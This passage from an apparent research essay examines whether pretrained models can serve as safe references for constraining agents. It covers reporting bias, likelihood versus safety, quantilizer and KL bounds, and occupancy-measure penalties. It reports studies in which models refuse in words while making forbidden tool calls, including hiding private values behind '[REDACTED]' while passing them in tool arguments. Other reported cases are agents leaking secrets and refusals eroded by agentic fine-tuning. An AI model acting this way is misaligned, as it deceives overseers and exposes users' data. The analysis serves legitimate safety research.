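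A count of trajectories should use the final training mixture, because the number in a raw crawl could differ a lot from the number used in training. Filters for prose quality may remove logs, which repeat lines and contain many symbols, and developers often train on some sources several times.

### What written procedures leave out

Tutorial writers already know which method worked, so they leave out failed attempts. They also leave out most of the terminal's output because it would differ on another machine. They seldom mention permission, since readers presumably own the computer or have authority over it. An administrator who finds unlabelled backups on a full disk and decides to leave them alone has no procedure to describe in a tutorial.

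Xu and colleagues' prompts give some idea of how much is missing. The researchers tell the model that writes the conversations to check identity or status before acting, consider the effect of every change, and get the user's explicit confirmation before an irreversible one. The refinement prompt adds tool errors, permission checks, and at least one trap for the assistant. Refinement roughly doubles the average number of tool calls per conversation, from 7.8 to 16.3, but some of the increase comes from extra difficulty the researchers wanted for training rather than from filling in omissions.

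A model can also fill the gaps badly. In one of the paper's full examples, a page about picture frames becomes a conversation in which a customer wants non-glare glass. A tool rejects a frame of 56 by 76 cm, and the assistant explains that the maximum is 60 by 70 cm. The assistant then recommends a frame of 54 by 74 cm, which is still too large, so what looks like a safety check fails to keep the order within the limit.

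Omissions change the probabilities that a model learns, even if it fits the text perfectly. Consider what administrators do after `df -h` shows a full disk, and suppose that writers record some of these actions much more often than others:

| Next action | Share in actual work | Chance that a writer records it | Share in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look inside the largest folder | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
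| Delete old build files | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Stop and ask somebody | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The last column is the product of the previous two, rescaled to sum to one. Deletion becomes the most likely action in the text, although administrators do it only a fifth of the time. Texts that omit the inspection and start with the deletion would raise its share further.

Finished software work has a similar gap. In *AgentLogs*, a study of coding agents on GitHub, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) point out that a pull request, a proposed code change, shows the outcome of an agent's work but not the process. A reader can't see which files the agent opened, which commands it ran, or how it responded when a test failed. Agents' own accounts of their work are also much shorter than their logs. The coding sessions analysed in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) contain 355,942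 turns in which an agent used a tool and 41,622 in which it wrote a response, a ratio of about 8.6 to 1. One response can cover several actions, so the ratio doesn't show that anything important is missing, but training a model only on the responses would leave out most of the individual steps.

### Agent-written code in public repositories

Coding agents came into wide use in the first half of 2025, and much of their work is now public. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced AIDev, a dataset of 456,535 pull requests that agents had opened on GitHub. About 90% came from OpenAI's Codex, released in May 2025. A later release, which Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe in *AIDev*, contains 932,791 pull requests from five agents in 116,211 repositories, with a cutoff of 1 August 2025. AIDev identifies agents by their bot accounts, platform labels and commit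 metadata, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). It therefore misses changes that developers submitted under their own names without these markers.

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimated that 15% to 19% of GitHub projects showed traces of agents in mid-October 2025. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found that by April 2026 such traces appeared in at least 26% of older projects and 72% of those created after August 2025. Projects in both groups had some popularity and a substantial amount of code.

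A trace can be just a configuration file, so these percentages overstate how much code the agents wrote. But among the newer projects with traces, about 41% had identifiable AI help in more than a fifth of their commits (saved sets of changes), compared with 21% of the older ones. The newer projects that use agents also include shell scripts more often, so agents may have written a good part of the recent public text that a model would learn shell commands from.

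Agents' share of pull requests has risen too. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) reports that agents co-authored 2% of pull requests in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026, across a million open-source repositories. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (2026) reports that agents started 17% of pull requests across GitHub in March 2026 and over 40% by September. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese article on the same GitHub figures, gives about 110 million such pull requests for September alone.

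These shares don't carry over to the public web, because a crawler can't read private repositories. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025), an earlier edition of the company's annual report, found that public repositories received only about 18.5% of contributions.

### Transcripts that agents leave behind

Pull requests contain code and descriptions, and some developers also publish the agent sessions that produced them. The tool SpecStory saves conversations with coding agents as Markdown files in a project's folder. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) collected 14,789 such sessions, dated September 2024 to April 2026, from 1,441 public repositories. They contain the user's prompts, the agent's responses, and traces of file edits and commands. A crawler that collects public code would pick up these files unless a filter removed them.

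*SWE-chat* (2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions, with 2 million tool calls, from developers who chose to log them publicly. Developers have to commit these records to their repositories, and Richards and colleagues say this biases the sample towards success.

Richards and colleagues' own dataset avoids this problem and is much larger. They collected 635,886 sessions from May 2025 to September 2026, whatever the outcome, using the logs that GitHub displays for its cloud agents on public repositories. The logs contain 28.5 million tool calls with their arguments and results, and over 10 million involve a shell. Many sessions ended in an error or an unmerged pull request, so the logs include the failed attempts that tutorials omit. Because an agent chose the actions, they don't show people stopping for good reasons.

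An ordinary crawl may well miss these logs on GitHub, since the researchers needed an undocumented interface to collect them. They have published the dataset on Hugging Face under a licence that permits reuse, so full trajectories are now easy to obtain in large numbers, though they are still a small part of a modern corpus. The log files take up 63 GB, or about 16 billion tokens at four bytes per token, which is less than a tenth of the trajectory tokens in Tencent's Youtu-LLM corpus. This comparison is very rough because of compression and metadata. Growth is also uncertain, since new sessions fell from about 3,000 a day in early April 2026 to about 840 by September.

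### What this does to a human prior

A reference trained on text from 2020 described mostly what people wrote about their work. One trained on text from 2026 also describes what agents did, and a small share of agent logs can have a large effect. Suppose a fraction λ of the training documents are runs of one type of agent, and the model predicts the whole mixture perfectly. Write μ(τ) for that agent's probability of a run τ. The model must then give every run at least λ times that probability, so

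ρ(τ) ≥ λ · μ(τ), and therefore KL(μ ‖ ρ) ≤ log(1/λ)

If one document in a thousand is an agent log, the limit is about 6.9 nats for a whole run of any length. An agent that behaves exactly like those in the logs would therefore stay within the 10-nat budget from Cohen and colleagues' experiment, even though it wouldn't behave like a person.

Conditioning on the prompt probably makes the effective share much higher. A harness typically supplies a list of tools with typed parameters, and text of that form comes almost entirely from agents and the people who build them, so a good predictor would continue it as an agent would. The sessions that Richards and colleagues collected also come from few sources. GitHub's Copilot agent accounts for 98.8% of the recorded workflow runs, and Claude models account for at least 56% of sessions. A reference trained on these sessions could reproduce the habits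 of a few commercial systems, including any reward hacking they had learned, without the audits that some developers apply to their own trajectories.

An engineer who wants a mostly human prior could use only text from before 2025. That would exclude nearly all coding-agent logs, but also the documentation for every tool released since. Removing agent-written material from a newer crawl would keep the documentation, but the material has to be recognized first, and Robbes and colleagues see "strong signs" that their own methods miss some of it. A developer who pretrains on ordinary public text can therefore train a model on agent trajectories unintentionally.

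## From likely to normal, and from normal to safe

If a language model has learned its training text perfectly, its probability for `rm -rf build` equals how often that command comes next in text of this kind. An engineer who uses the model as a reference for an agent still has to infer that likely commands are normal, and that normal commands are safe on the agent's machine.

### Several spellings, one effect

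People write the same command in different ways. `du -sh *` and `du -hs *` differ only in the order of two letters, and both print the size of every folder. Suppose the reference gives these probabilities on the server with the full disk:

| Command | Effect | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf build` | Deletes the build folder | 0.30 |
| `du -sh *` | Prints folder sizes | 0.25 |
| `du -hs *` | Prints folder sizes | 0.20 |
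| `df -h` | Prints how full each disk is | 0.15 |
| Anything else | Various | 0.10 |

Printing the folder sizes is the most likely action, with a probability of 0.45, even though the most likely single string is a deletion command. Anyone who ranked the command strings by probability would wrongly conclude that administrators usually begin by deleting.

The remedy is to add up the probabilities of all strings that do the same thing. Fujikawa and colleagues define an action's probability in this way, as a sum over every token sequence that reduces to the same standardized action:

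π(a | h) = Σ π(v | h), over all token sequences v that reduce to a

The full sum can be computed where software can list every legal action, as in a simulated text-based household, but not for shell commands, because nobody can list every command that has a given effect.

Spelling also adds to the KL divergence. If one groups strings by their effect, the total splits into two parts:

KL over strings = KL over effects + average KL among the strings within each effect

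An agent that always runs `du -sh *` has a divergence of about 1.39 nats, of which 0.80 comes from always choosing to print folder sizes and 0.59 from always using the same spelling. The optimal policy under a KL penalty avoids the 0.59 because it raises the probability of both spellings by the same factor. Agents trained with reinforcement learning may well settle on one wording anyway, as the chat models in *Predicting vs. Acting* did with prose. Part of an agent's measured divergence may therefore reflect only how it spells its commands.

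The opposite problem is that one command can have different effects. Suppose a company has 100 build servers. On 97 of them, the build folder contains only files that anyone can regenerate, but on the other three it holds the only copy of a signed release. If the model's input doesn't include the folder's contents, `rm -rf build` has a probability of 0.30 on all 100. That may accurately reflect what administrators do on average, but the probability is no lower on the three servers where they would stop.

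A better harness can help here. The standard harness in Fujikawa and colleagues' experiments gives the model the first observation and the last four steps, so a directory listing from six steps ago would be missing. With the listing, the model could at least assign the deletion a lower probability, but it would still have to recognize from a file name that the file is irreplaceable.

### What people mention and what they do

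A perfect model of text can be a poor model of behaviour because people write about what is worth mentioning and leave out what readers can take for granted. Gordon and Van Durme called this reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). In the large text collection they counted, "murdered" occurs more often than "blinked", although people blink thousands of times a day.

For two actions a and b, the effect is a simple multiplication:

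(share of a in text) / (share of b in text) = (how often people do a / how often they do b) × (how readily they report a / how readily they report b)

In the earlier example of omissions from tutorials, administrators inspected a folder 3.5 times as often as they deleted, but writers were 4.5 times as likely to record a deletion as an inspection, so deletions appeared more often in the text. More text of the same kind would only give the model a more precise estimate of how often writers record each action, which would still differ from how often administrators perform it.

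The bias also penalizes good behaviour. An agent that copied those administrators exactly, inspecting 70% of the time, deleting 20% and asking someone 10%, would diverge from the text by about 0.32 nats at each such decision, whereas one that copied the text would delete more than half the time and have zero divergence.

Reporting bias doesn't always favour careless actions. People write at length about accidental deletions because they are rare and painful, so a model's training data contains far more accounts of such disasters than an average administrator experiences. Whether this makes the model more cautious presumably depends on the context. It may predict a backup command after a paragraph of warnings, but in a bare terminal session the only context is the preceding commands.

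Agent trajectories have a version of the same problem. If developers keep only successful runs, the reporting rate is 1 for runs that pass the check and 0 for all others. In principle, developers could correct for either bias by dividing each action's share by its reporting rate. But estimating those rates would require logs of complete working sessions, and anyone with enough of these logs could train the reference on them directly.

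### Do likelihoods track competence?

If likely actions are what competent agents do, a model that assigns high probability to a competent agent's actions should itself be competent. Fujikawa and colleagues tested a similar idea. Two models attempted 250 tasks in the ALFWorld household simulation, producing 500 recorded trajectories with 10,388 steps. A hundred open-weight models then scored every recorded action without running anything. The researchers used the scores to predict how often each of these models would succeed on 50 different household tasks.

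They tried two ways of using the scores. The simpler one takes a model's mean log-likelihood over all recorded actions. The other subtracts that mean from each action's log-likelihood, which shows how far each action scores above or below the model's mean. Suppose one model gives three actions log-likelihoods of −0.1, −0.1 and −5.8, and another gives each of them −2. Both have a mean of −2, but subtracting it leaves 1.9, 1.9 and −3.8 for the first model and 0, 0 and 0 for the second.

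To predict a model's success rate from its pattern, the researchers found the models with the most similar patterns and averaged their measured success rates. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual success rates, with a prediction from the model's size for comparison:

| Test tasks | Size | Mean log-likelihood | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household) | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
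| TextWorld (text games) | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| BFCL (function calls) | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| MiniWoB++ (web pages) | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

On ALFWorld, predictions from the mean log-likelihood had a typical error of 16.0 percentage points, barely better than the 16.4 from predicting the same average success rate for every model. The pattern reduced the error to 9.0 points, but it didn't transfer equally well to other environments. For web pages, a different prediction method raised the correlation to 0.56, still lower than with size alone.

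Models with similar patterns of probabilities also tended to take similar sequences of actions when run, more so than models of similar size. On ALFWorld, this held even between models from different developers, and similar patterns predicted similar behaviour better than similar success rates did. A model's probabilities therefore contain information about how it acts. But estimating its competence from them requires success rates already measured on other models, and the correlation of 0.88 depends on having 99 such rates.

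The study is only indirect evidence about references, because it compares models on a fixed set of actions, while a reference compares actions under a single model. It doesn't test whether more likely actions are more competent on average within one model, and they could still be. The 100 models also seem to include no pretrained-only model. Most have names ending in "Instruct", "chat" or a similar label, the rest appear to be post-trained as well, and each scored the actions through its own chat template. A web-text prior might give a different result.

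### Bits per byte on agent trajectories

Some developers nevertheless use average likelihood to judge a model before post-training. IQuest Research, according to *IQuest-Q1*, computes bits per byte on agent trajectories that it keeps out of the training data. For a text of B bytes, the standard definition is

BPB = −(1/B) · Σ log₂ ρ(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens allows a fair comparison between models that split text differently. A lower value means that the model finds the behaviour of competent agents more likely. The measure is cheap because the model doesn't have to generate anything, and it can register small improvements long before the model can complete whole tasks.

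The results on 100 different models may understate how well it works for comparing checkpoints of one model. However, it leaves out much of what a test of a reference should cover.

An average over bytes gives little weight to short, decisive commands. Suppose a recorded run of 20,000 bytes includes one careless `rm -rf build`. If the model's probability for that command rises from 0.001 to 0.50, the score improves by about 9 bits in total, or less than 0.0005 bits per byte. Slightly better prediction of the source code the agent wrote in the same run could easily improve the score more.

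The score also depends only on the recorded actions. Suppose two models each give the recorded action a probability of 0.90. One spreads the remaining 0.10 over harmless checks, and the other puts all of it on deleting the database. They score the same at that step, even though an engineer would most want to know about this difference in a reference. Average log-likelihood shares this weakness with the reversed KL penalty that Liu and Hua used.

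IQuest Research also breaks long tasks into single abilities and tests how reliably the model performs each one. A similar test for a reference could give it histories in which a careful administrator would stop, and record the probability it assigns to every destructive command.

### Tools known by their names

For an unfamiliar tool, the model has little to go on except its name and its description. Elder, Murthi and colleagues (2025), in *Live API-Bench*, tested how much the name matters. They turned questions about 11 databases into tasks for tool-calling agents, in three versions:

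- SLOT-BIRD has seven general tools, such as one for filtering and one for sorting, and the agent has to fill in the details.
- SEL-BIRD has many narrower tools, about 49 per question, including a separate one to fetch each column.
- REST-BIRD offers about 125 highly specific tools per question, and a single correct call gives the answer.

The researchers then replaced every tool and argument name with a meaningless label such as `FUNC_12` or `ARG_1`, but kept the descriptions. On REST-BIRD, where agents had completed 32% to 50% of tasks, performance fell by only about 3%. On the other two versions, it fell to nearly zero.

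The collapse suggests that models rely heavily on names, but the agents had completed only 5% to 17% of those tasks to begin with, so their success rate could not fall far. Elder and colleagues attribute the difference to the descriptions, which are detailed in REST-BIRD and generic in the other versions. A good description can apparently replace a good name. The agents used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and current ones would probably do better.

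This matters for the in-house backup program with a `purge` command. A reference given only the command's name will treat it like other commands called `purge`. If the harness also passes on a full help page, the reference has a better basis for its probabilities. But every tool in *Live API-Bench* only reads data, so the test can't show whether a sentence about permanent deletion, within a long description, would affect a model's probabilities.

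Models also recommend software packages that don't exist. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples and checked whether the packages the code relied on existed. About 5% of the packages recommended by commercial models didn't exist, compared with about 22% for open models. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten repetitions, so these names were likely outputs rather than occasional slips.

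An invented package is likely without being normal, since no competent programmer has ever installed it. It can become dangerous if an attacker notices the name and publishes harmful code under it. The models in that study are now old, and the rates may have changed considerably, but the problem still arises because a name can fit the pattern of real names perfectly and refer to nothing.

### Ordinary commands in the wrong place

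A command can be normal by any standard and still be harmful where the agent runs it. Tutorials and project documentation contain many examples:

| Command | Ordinary use | Where it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| `chmod -R 777 uploads` | Gets rid of a "permission denied" error | A shared server, where every account can now change the files |
| `git reset --hard` | Returns a project to its last saved version | A folder containing a colleague's unsaved changes |
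| `docker compose down -v` | Resets a test environment | A live system whose database is stored in one of the deleted volumes |

Whether a command is safe sometimes depends on the commands around it. The line `cd build; rm -rf *` enters the build folder and empties it. If that folder doesn't exist, `cd` fails and `rm` empties the current folder instead. Replacing the semicolon with `&&` would prevent the deletion in that case. The two versions look almost equally ordinary and usually do the same thing.

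A missing argument can also widen a call's effect. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested agents with simulated company tools, including on requests for data the agent was allowed to see. One request was only for the value of a logging setting. DeepSeek V3.2 looked it up correctly, then called the same configuration tool again without naming a setting, which returned the full configuration, including secrets. There was no sign of bad intent, and leaving out an optional argument is normal. Across the 3,887 permitted requests, the agents made a forbidden call in 3.8%. The rate was 1.8% with a neutral prompt and 7.7% with one that encouraged tool use.

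Programmers often write insecure code, so a model that predicts their code well will write it too. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, gave GitHub Copilot 89 programming scenarios in which a known kind of security flaw was possible. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. At the time, Copilot ran on a model that OpenAI had trained mostly to predict text and public code, so it was closer to a web-text prior than today's assistants are.

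Later models had been through much more post-training, but a 2025 test by Veracode, a company that sells code-security tools, still found flaws in 45% of samples from more than 100 models. Both tests used tasks that invite such flaws, so neither figure estimates how often they occur in ordinary programming. The tests also predate current models, but they show that code can be typical and work as intended while being unsafe.

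### Unusual commands are mostly harmless

The harmful actions described so far have been ordinary. A defender of the reference might reply that harmful actions are still more unusual than harmless ones on average, so penalising unusual actions prevents some harm. Security engineers have long experience with this idea, because many intrusion detection systems raise an alarm when behaviour departs from a learned norm.

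Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001) tested several such methods in *Computer Intrusion*, using 15,000 Unix commands recorded from each of 70 people. For 50 of them, they treated the first 5,000 commands as the norm and divided the rest into blocks of 100. They replaced some of these blocks with commands from the other 20 people, who stood in for intruders. A method that looked for commands new to an account, or used by few people, caught 39.4% of the intruders' blocks and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the others.

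That sounds useful until one considers how rare intruders are. Suppose they produce one block in 10,000. Among a million blocks, 100 come from intruders, and the method catches about 39 of them. It also flags about 14,000 of the 999,900 harmless blocks. Only about one alarm in 360 is real, and 61 intrusions go unnoticed. In terms of odds,

odds of an intruder after an alarm = odds before × (detection rate / false alarm rate)

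The alarm multiplies the odds by 28, which is real evidence, but odds of 1 to 9,999 only improve to about 1 to 355.

The "intruders" in these data were ordinary users doing their own work, so their commands were unusual for the account but not harmful. The recordings contained only command names, not arguments, so deleting a temporary file would have looked the same as deleting a database.

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why anomaly detectors were rarely used in practice when machine learning had succeeded in so many fields. They answered in part that learning methods are better at recognizing things similar to those they have seen than at deciding what an unfamiliar thing means. They also described a semantic gap between a report that something is abnormal and a judgement that it is an attack. The same gap exists between a low probability for a shell command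 and a judgement that the command is unsafe.

Rare harm is less of a problem for a KL penalty than for an alarm, because nobody has to investigate each unusual command. The agent needs a larger reward to choose it. If harmful commands are 28 times as likely as harmless ones to look unusual, the penalty deters a much larger share of harmful commands than of harmless ones, though the agent also leaves some useful but unusual work undone. But that ratio depends on the kind of harm. It may be high for deleting a database, which administrators seldom do, but close to 1 for running `docker compose down -v` on the wrong server, in which case the penalty gives little or no protection.

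### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model can also give unsafe actions a high probability while what it writes sounds safe. In the main part of their study, Cartagena and Teixeira gave six models requests that they should refuse, across six fields such as medicine, finance and law. Some requests were plain, and others used known tricks for getting around a model's training. Each agent had four or five simulated tools. Fixed rules decided whether a call was forbidden, for example a query for patient records where the agent was allowed only a summary of side effects. The table shows the percentage of runs without a forbidden call:

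| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt with safety instructions | Prompt encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

Most of the difference between models comes from how often they use tools. With the neutral prompt, Claude made no call in 74% of runs and DeepSeek in 7%. Among runs with at least one call, 11% to 24% were free of forbidden calls, depending on the model. Adding safety instructions to the prompt more than doubled GPT-5.2's percentage, so anyone who uses such a model as a reference has to specify its prompt as carefully as its weights.

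The paper's title refers to runs in which a model makes a forbidden call but refuses in its text. Even with safety instructions, this happened 219 times, in about 5% of runs, and at least once with every model. GPT-5.2 was the most extreme case. When the prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of its 266 refusals came with a forbidden call. In some runs, it replaced private details with "[REDACTED]" in its text but put the actual values in its tool call arguments.

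Not all of these cases are contradictions. Cartagena and Teixeira score the text of the final reply, after the last tool call, so a model may have fetched the records, identified what they were and then declined to pass them on. Fetching them was still forbidden, but this is a different failure from refusing and acting at the same moment. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that the order of events doesn't always show what the model intended.

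Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, avoid this problem by comparing separate runs. They wrote each harmful request in three versions: for ordinary chat, for an agent with tools, and for an agent with tools under extra pressure. For each model, they counted only the requests it had refused in chat. With tools but no extra pressure, Qwen3-14B made an unsafe call in 52% of these cases, Mistral-7B in 29%, Llama-3.1-70B in 23%, Gemma-3-27B in 13% and Command R 7B in 10%.

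Command R's figure is low more because it rarely called tools than because it used good judgement. It made a call for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Some of the gap between the versions may come from their wording rather than the presence of tools, since the chat version doesn't mention tools and the others name the ones to use.

Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models. At the point where a model begins its answer, they averaged its internal activations over harmful requests and over benign ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with refusal:

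r = (μ_harmful − μ_benign) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_benign‖

In four of the five models, activation along this direction was lower when tools were available. In all five, lower activation predicted unsafe calls. In a randomly chosen pair of one unsafe and one safe run, the unsafe run had the lower activation 76% to 86% of the time.

Restoring the activation to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from making a call rather than by making the call safer. Pushing harder along the same direction removed nearly all unsafe calls, but only at strengths that also suppressed harmless tool use or degraded the output. The direction evidently affects whether a model acts more than which action it chooses.

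All the models in both studies had been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so the results don't directly measure a pretrained prior. They do weaken one argument for using such a prior, which is that a base model that writes sensibly about database deletions will also assign sensible probabilities to the commands. If models trained to refuse don't carry that behaviour over to tool calls, we have little reason to assume that a model without such training carries over its written caution. A base model could easily predict a warning in a tutorial and the deletion itself in a terminal session, because each is typical of its kind of text. The same doubt applies to Jermyn's proposal to select among a good person's descriptions of a task.

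### What harmless agent training can remove

Training on agent trajectories could help close this gap because it teaches the model about calls directly, but it can also make the model less safe. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) took models that already had safety training and fine-tuned them on ordinary agent tasks, such as navigating websites and writing code. The models became better at these tasks, but also more willing to carry out harmful ones and less likely to refuse. This happened without any harmful examples in the fine-tuning data.

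Suppose an engineer fine-tunes a chat model on carefully audited trajectories and freezes the result as a reference. Even if the audit removed every harmful run, the reference could still be more likely than the original model to carry out harmful requests. A plausible reason is that every example shows the model complying. Hahm and colleagues reduced the problem by starting the agent's response with a short, automatically generated text, which steered it towards refusing harmful requests without much loss on harmless ones.

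The paper compares a safety-trained model before and after agent training. A web-text prior has no trained refusals to lose, so the result doesn't show that it would be the safer reference. Developers who add trajectories in mid-training do so before most safety training, so a checkpoint frozen at that stage would have few trained refusals with or without them.

### Limits that don't depend on probability

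Agent developers mostly don't rely on likelihood to prevent harm. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an open agent model called ROME, describes training on more than a million trajectories inside sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running programs. Each sandbox has its own network access rules, intended to limit the damage from a misbehaving or compromised agent. These rules block a forbidden connection regardless of the probability the model assigned to the command.

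Cartagena and Teixeira measured the effect of such rules. In a third of their runs, software blocked forbidden calls and removed private details from what the tools returned. With the neutral prompt, the share of runs in which a forbidden call led to private details in the model's text fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The agents attempted forbidden calls about as often as without the rules, although the study could have missed a drop of less than about 10 points.

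Rules for single calls can miss harm from a combination of calls. An agent may be allowed to read customer records and to send email, and neither call is unusual or forbidden unless the email contains the records. Cartagena and Teixeira cite earlier work in which attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time by combining individually harmless calls into harmful sequences.

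## Staying close to a reference over a long run

Some harm comes from combining calls that each look harmless, so a reference has to restrain the whole run as well as each action. Runs are now long, and *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) cites earlier work that puts them at 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens. Much of that text comes from tools, so it adds nothing to the KL divergence. If the model writes a tenth of a 500,000-token run, only 50,000 tokens contribute to the divergence.

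Those 50,000 tokens include any reasoning the model writes before it acts. Two policies could send identical commands and still diverge by many nats because they reason in different words. The divergence over commands alone is never larger than the total, but computing it requires adding up the probabilities of every line of reasoning that could lead to each command.

### Selecting once per run or at every step

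A quantilizer can apply its fraction q to complete runs or to single actions. With q = 0.1 over complete runs, its expected cost is at most 10 times the reference's, however long the runs are. If it instead samples from the top tenth at each of 50 steps, every step can multiply the probability of a run by 10, so the worst-case factor is 10^50. Since no probability exceeds 1, that bound rules out a certain disaster only if the reference's probability of it is below 10^−50. To keep the factor at 10, the agent needs

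(1/q)^50 = 10, which gives q = 10^(−1/50) ≈ 0.955

At each step, such an agent drops only the lowest-ranked 4.5% of the reference's probability.

Mild selection at each step works well with a competent reference, provided that the agent can recognize a mistake before making it. Suppose the reference acts sensibly with probability 0.90 at each of 50 steps, so that it completes 0.5% of its runs without a mistake. Selecting with q = 0.955, which drops the worst 4.5% of actions at each step, raises the probability of a sensible action to 0.942 and the share of faultless runs to about 5%. Selecting with q = 0.1 over complete runs would achieve the same share. If the reference acts sensibly with probability 0.98, dropping 4.5% at each step removes every mistake.

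If only the final result shows which run was best, the agent has to complete several runs before choosing one. It could sample ten and keep the best, but ten attempts at clearing a disk need ten copies of the server. A company can copy a server, but not its payment provider or its customers' inboxes. The agent could instead predict how ten plans would turn out, but it would then be choosing by its predictions rather than by actual results.

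The factor of 10^50 applies to harm that depends on all 50 choices. Suppose a data leak requires three specific calls at three fixed steps, each with a probability of 0.01 under the reference, and the reward favours all three. A 0.1-quantilizer at every step raises each probability to 0.10, so the leak becomes more frequent, rising from one run in a million to one in a thousand.

The bound also improves greatly if the reference is safe in every situation the agent could reach. Let ε be the reference's highest probability of immediate harm in any of these situations. The quantilizer's probability of harm is then at most ε/q at each step and at most Tε/q over T steps. With ε at one in a million, q = 0.1 and 50 steps, the limit is 0.05%. The exponential factor arises because the agent's early choices can lead to situations where the reference itself behaves badly. The better bound therefore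 requires a reference that is also safe on unfamiliar servers, which an average over its usual runs can't establish.

### What a total in nats allows

Making an event of probability p certain takes at least ln(1/p) nats, which is where the earlier figure of 1 in 22,000 for 10 nats came from. Raising the probability from p to some r below 1 takes at least

r · ln(r/p) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))

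A policy can raise the probability of an event from one in a million runs under the reference to one in ten with a KL divergence of about 1.06 nats over the whole run. A KL budget that sounds strict can therefore allow a rare event to become a hundred thousand times more likely, provided it still happens in only a tenth of runs.

Developers often set or report the divergence per token. An average of 0.001 nats per token allows 50 nats over 50,000 tokens, which is enough to make certain an event that has a probability of about 2 × 10^−22 under the reference. Keeping the run to 10 nats would require an average of 0.0002. A fixed average therefore becomes a looser limit as runs get longer. Cohen and colleagues found that longer conversations with the same total divergence didn't weaken the effect they were studying.

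Longer runs also give the agent more chances to take a rare action. Suppose the reference deletes the database with probability 0.0001 at each step. Forcing the deletion at one particular step takes 9.2 nats. But the reference deletes the database at some point in about 0.5% of 50-step runs, so an agent that always acts as the reference does in those runs needs only 5.3 nats.

The total divergence doesn't show which differences in behavior produced it. Suppose an agent matches the reference throughout a 50,000-token run except at one step, where it always deletes the database and the reference would do so with probability 0.01. Its divergence is 4.6 nats, or 0.00009 per token. A second agent sends the same commands as the reference but phrases its explanations slightly differently throughout, by 0.001 nats per token. Its divergence is 50 nats, though it leaves the server in the same state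 as the reference would. Gill and colleagues similarly observe that task success depends on a small fraction of a trajectory's tokens.

### Comparing the states that policies reach

The two agents differ most obviously in the condition of the server afterwards. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a penalty on differences of this kind. They compare occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each state s and takes each action a there:

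d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s and aₜ = a} ]

The indicator 1{…} is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. Discounting by γ is like stopping the run with probability 1 − γ after each step, so γ = 0.98 corresponds to an average of 50 steps.

If an agent deletes the database at step 5 of a 50-step run, the database is missing for about 90% of the run, so one short command shifts most of the occupancy measure. Rephrasing the agent's explanations doesn't change the measure if the state describes only the server.

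Laidlaw and colleagues measure the difference with KL divergence or, preferably, with the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(d_π ‖ d_ρ) = Σ d_π(s, a)² / d_ρ(s, a) − 1

Suppose the database is missing for 90% of the agent's time and 0.1% of the reference's. If we consider only whether it is missing, the KL divergence is 5.9 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about 809. If the reference's share were 0.01%, KL would rise only to 8.0, but chi-squared would rise to about 8,100. Chi-squared divergence therefore reflects large ratios, which a quantilizer limits, much better than KL does.

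Their argument for chi-squared starts from the designers' reward, R̃, which stands in for the true reward R that they can't write down. Under the reference's occupancy measure, the two have a correlation r above zero and standard deviations σ_R̃ and σ_R. Write J(π, R) for the policy's average reward over its occupancy measure. As long as the agent never visits a state and action that the reference never visits,

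(J(π, R) − J(ρ, R)) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [ (J(π, R̃) − J(ρ, R̃)) / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²(d_π ‖ d_ρ)) ]

To prove this, we scale both rewards to have mean zero and variance one under the reference, then subtract r times the true reward from the designers' reward. The remainder has variance 1 − r², so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far its average can move for a given chi-squared divergence.

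Suppose r is 0.8, the agent has improved the designers' reward by 0.4 standard deviations, and the chi-squared divergence is 0.25. The square-root term is 0.3, so the true reward has improved by at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8, or 0.125 standard deviations. With a divergence of 1 and an improvement of 0.5, the bound is negative, so the true reward may not have improved.

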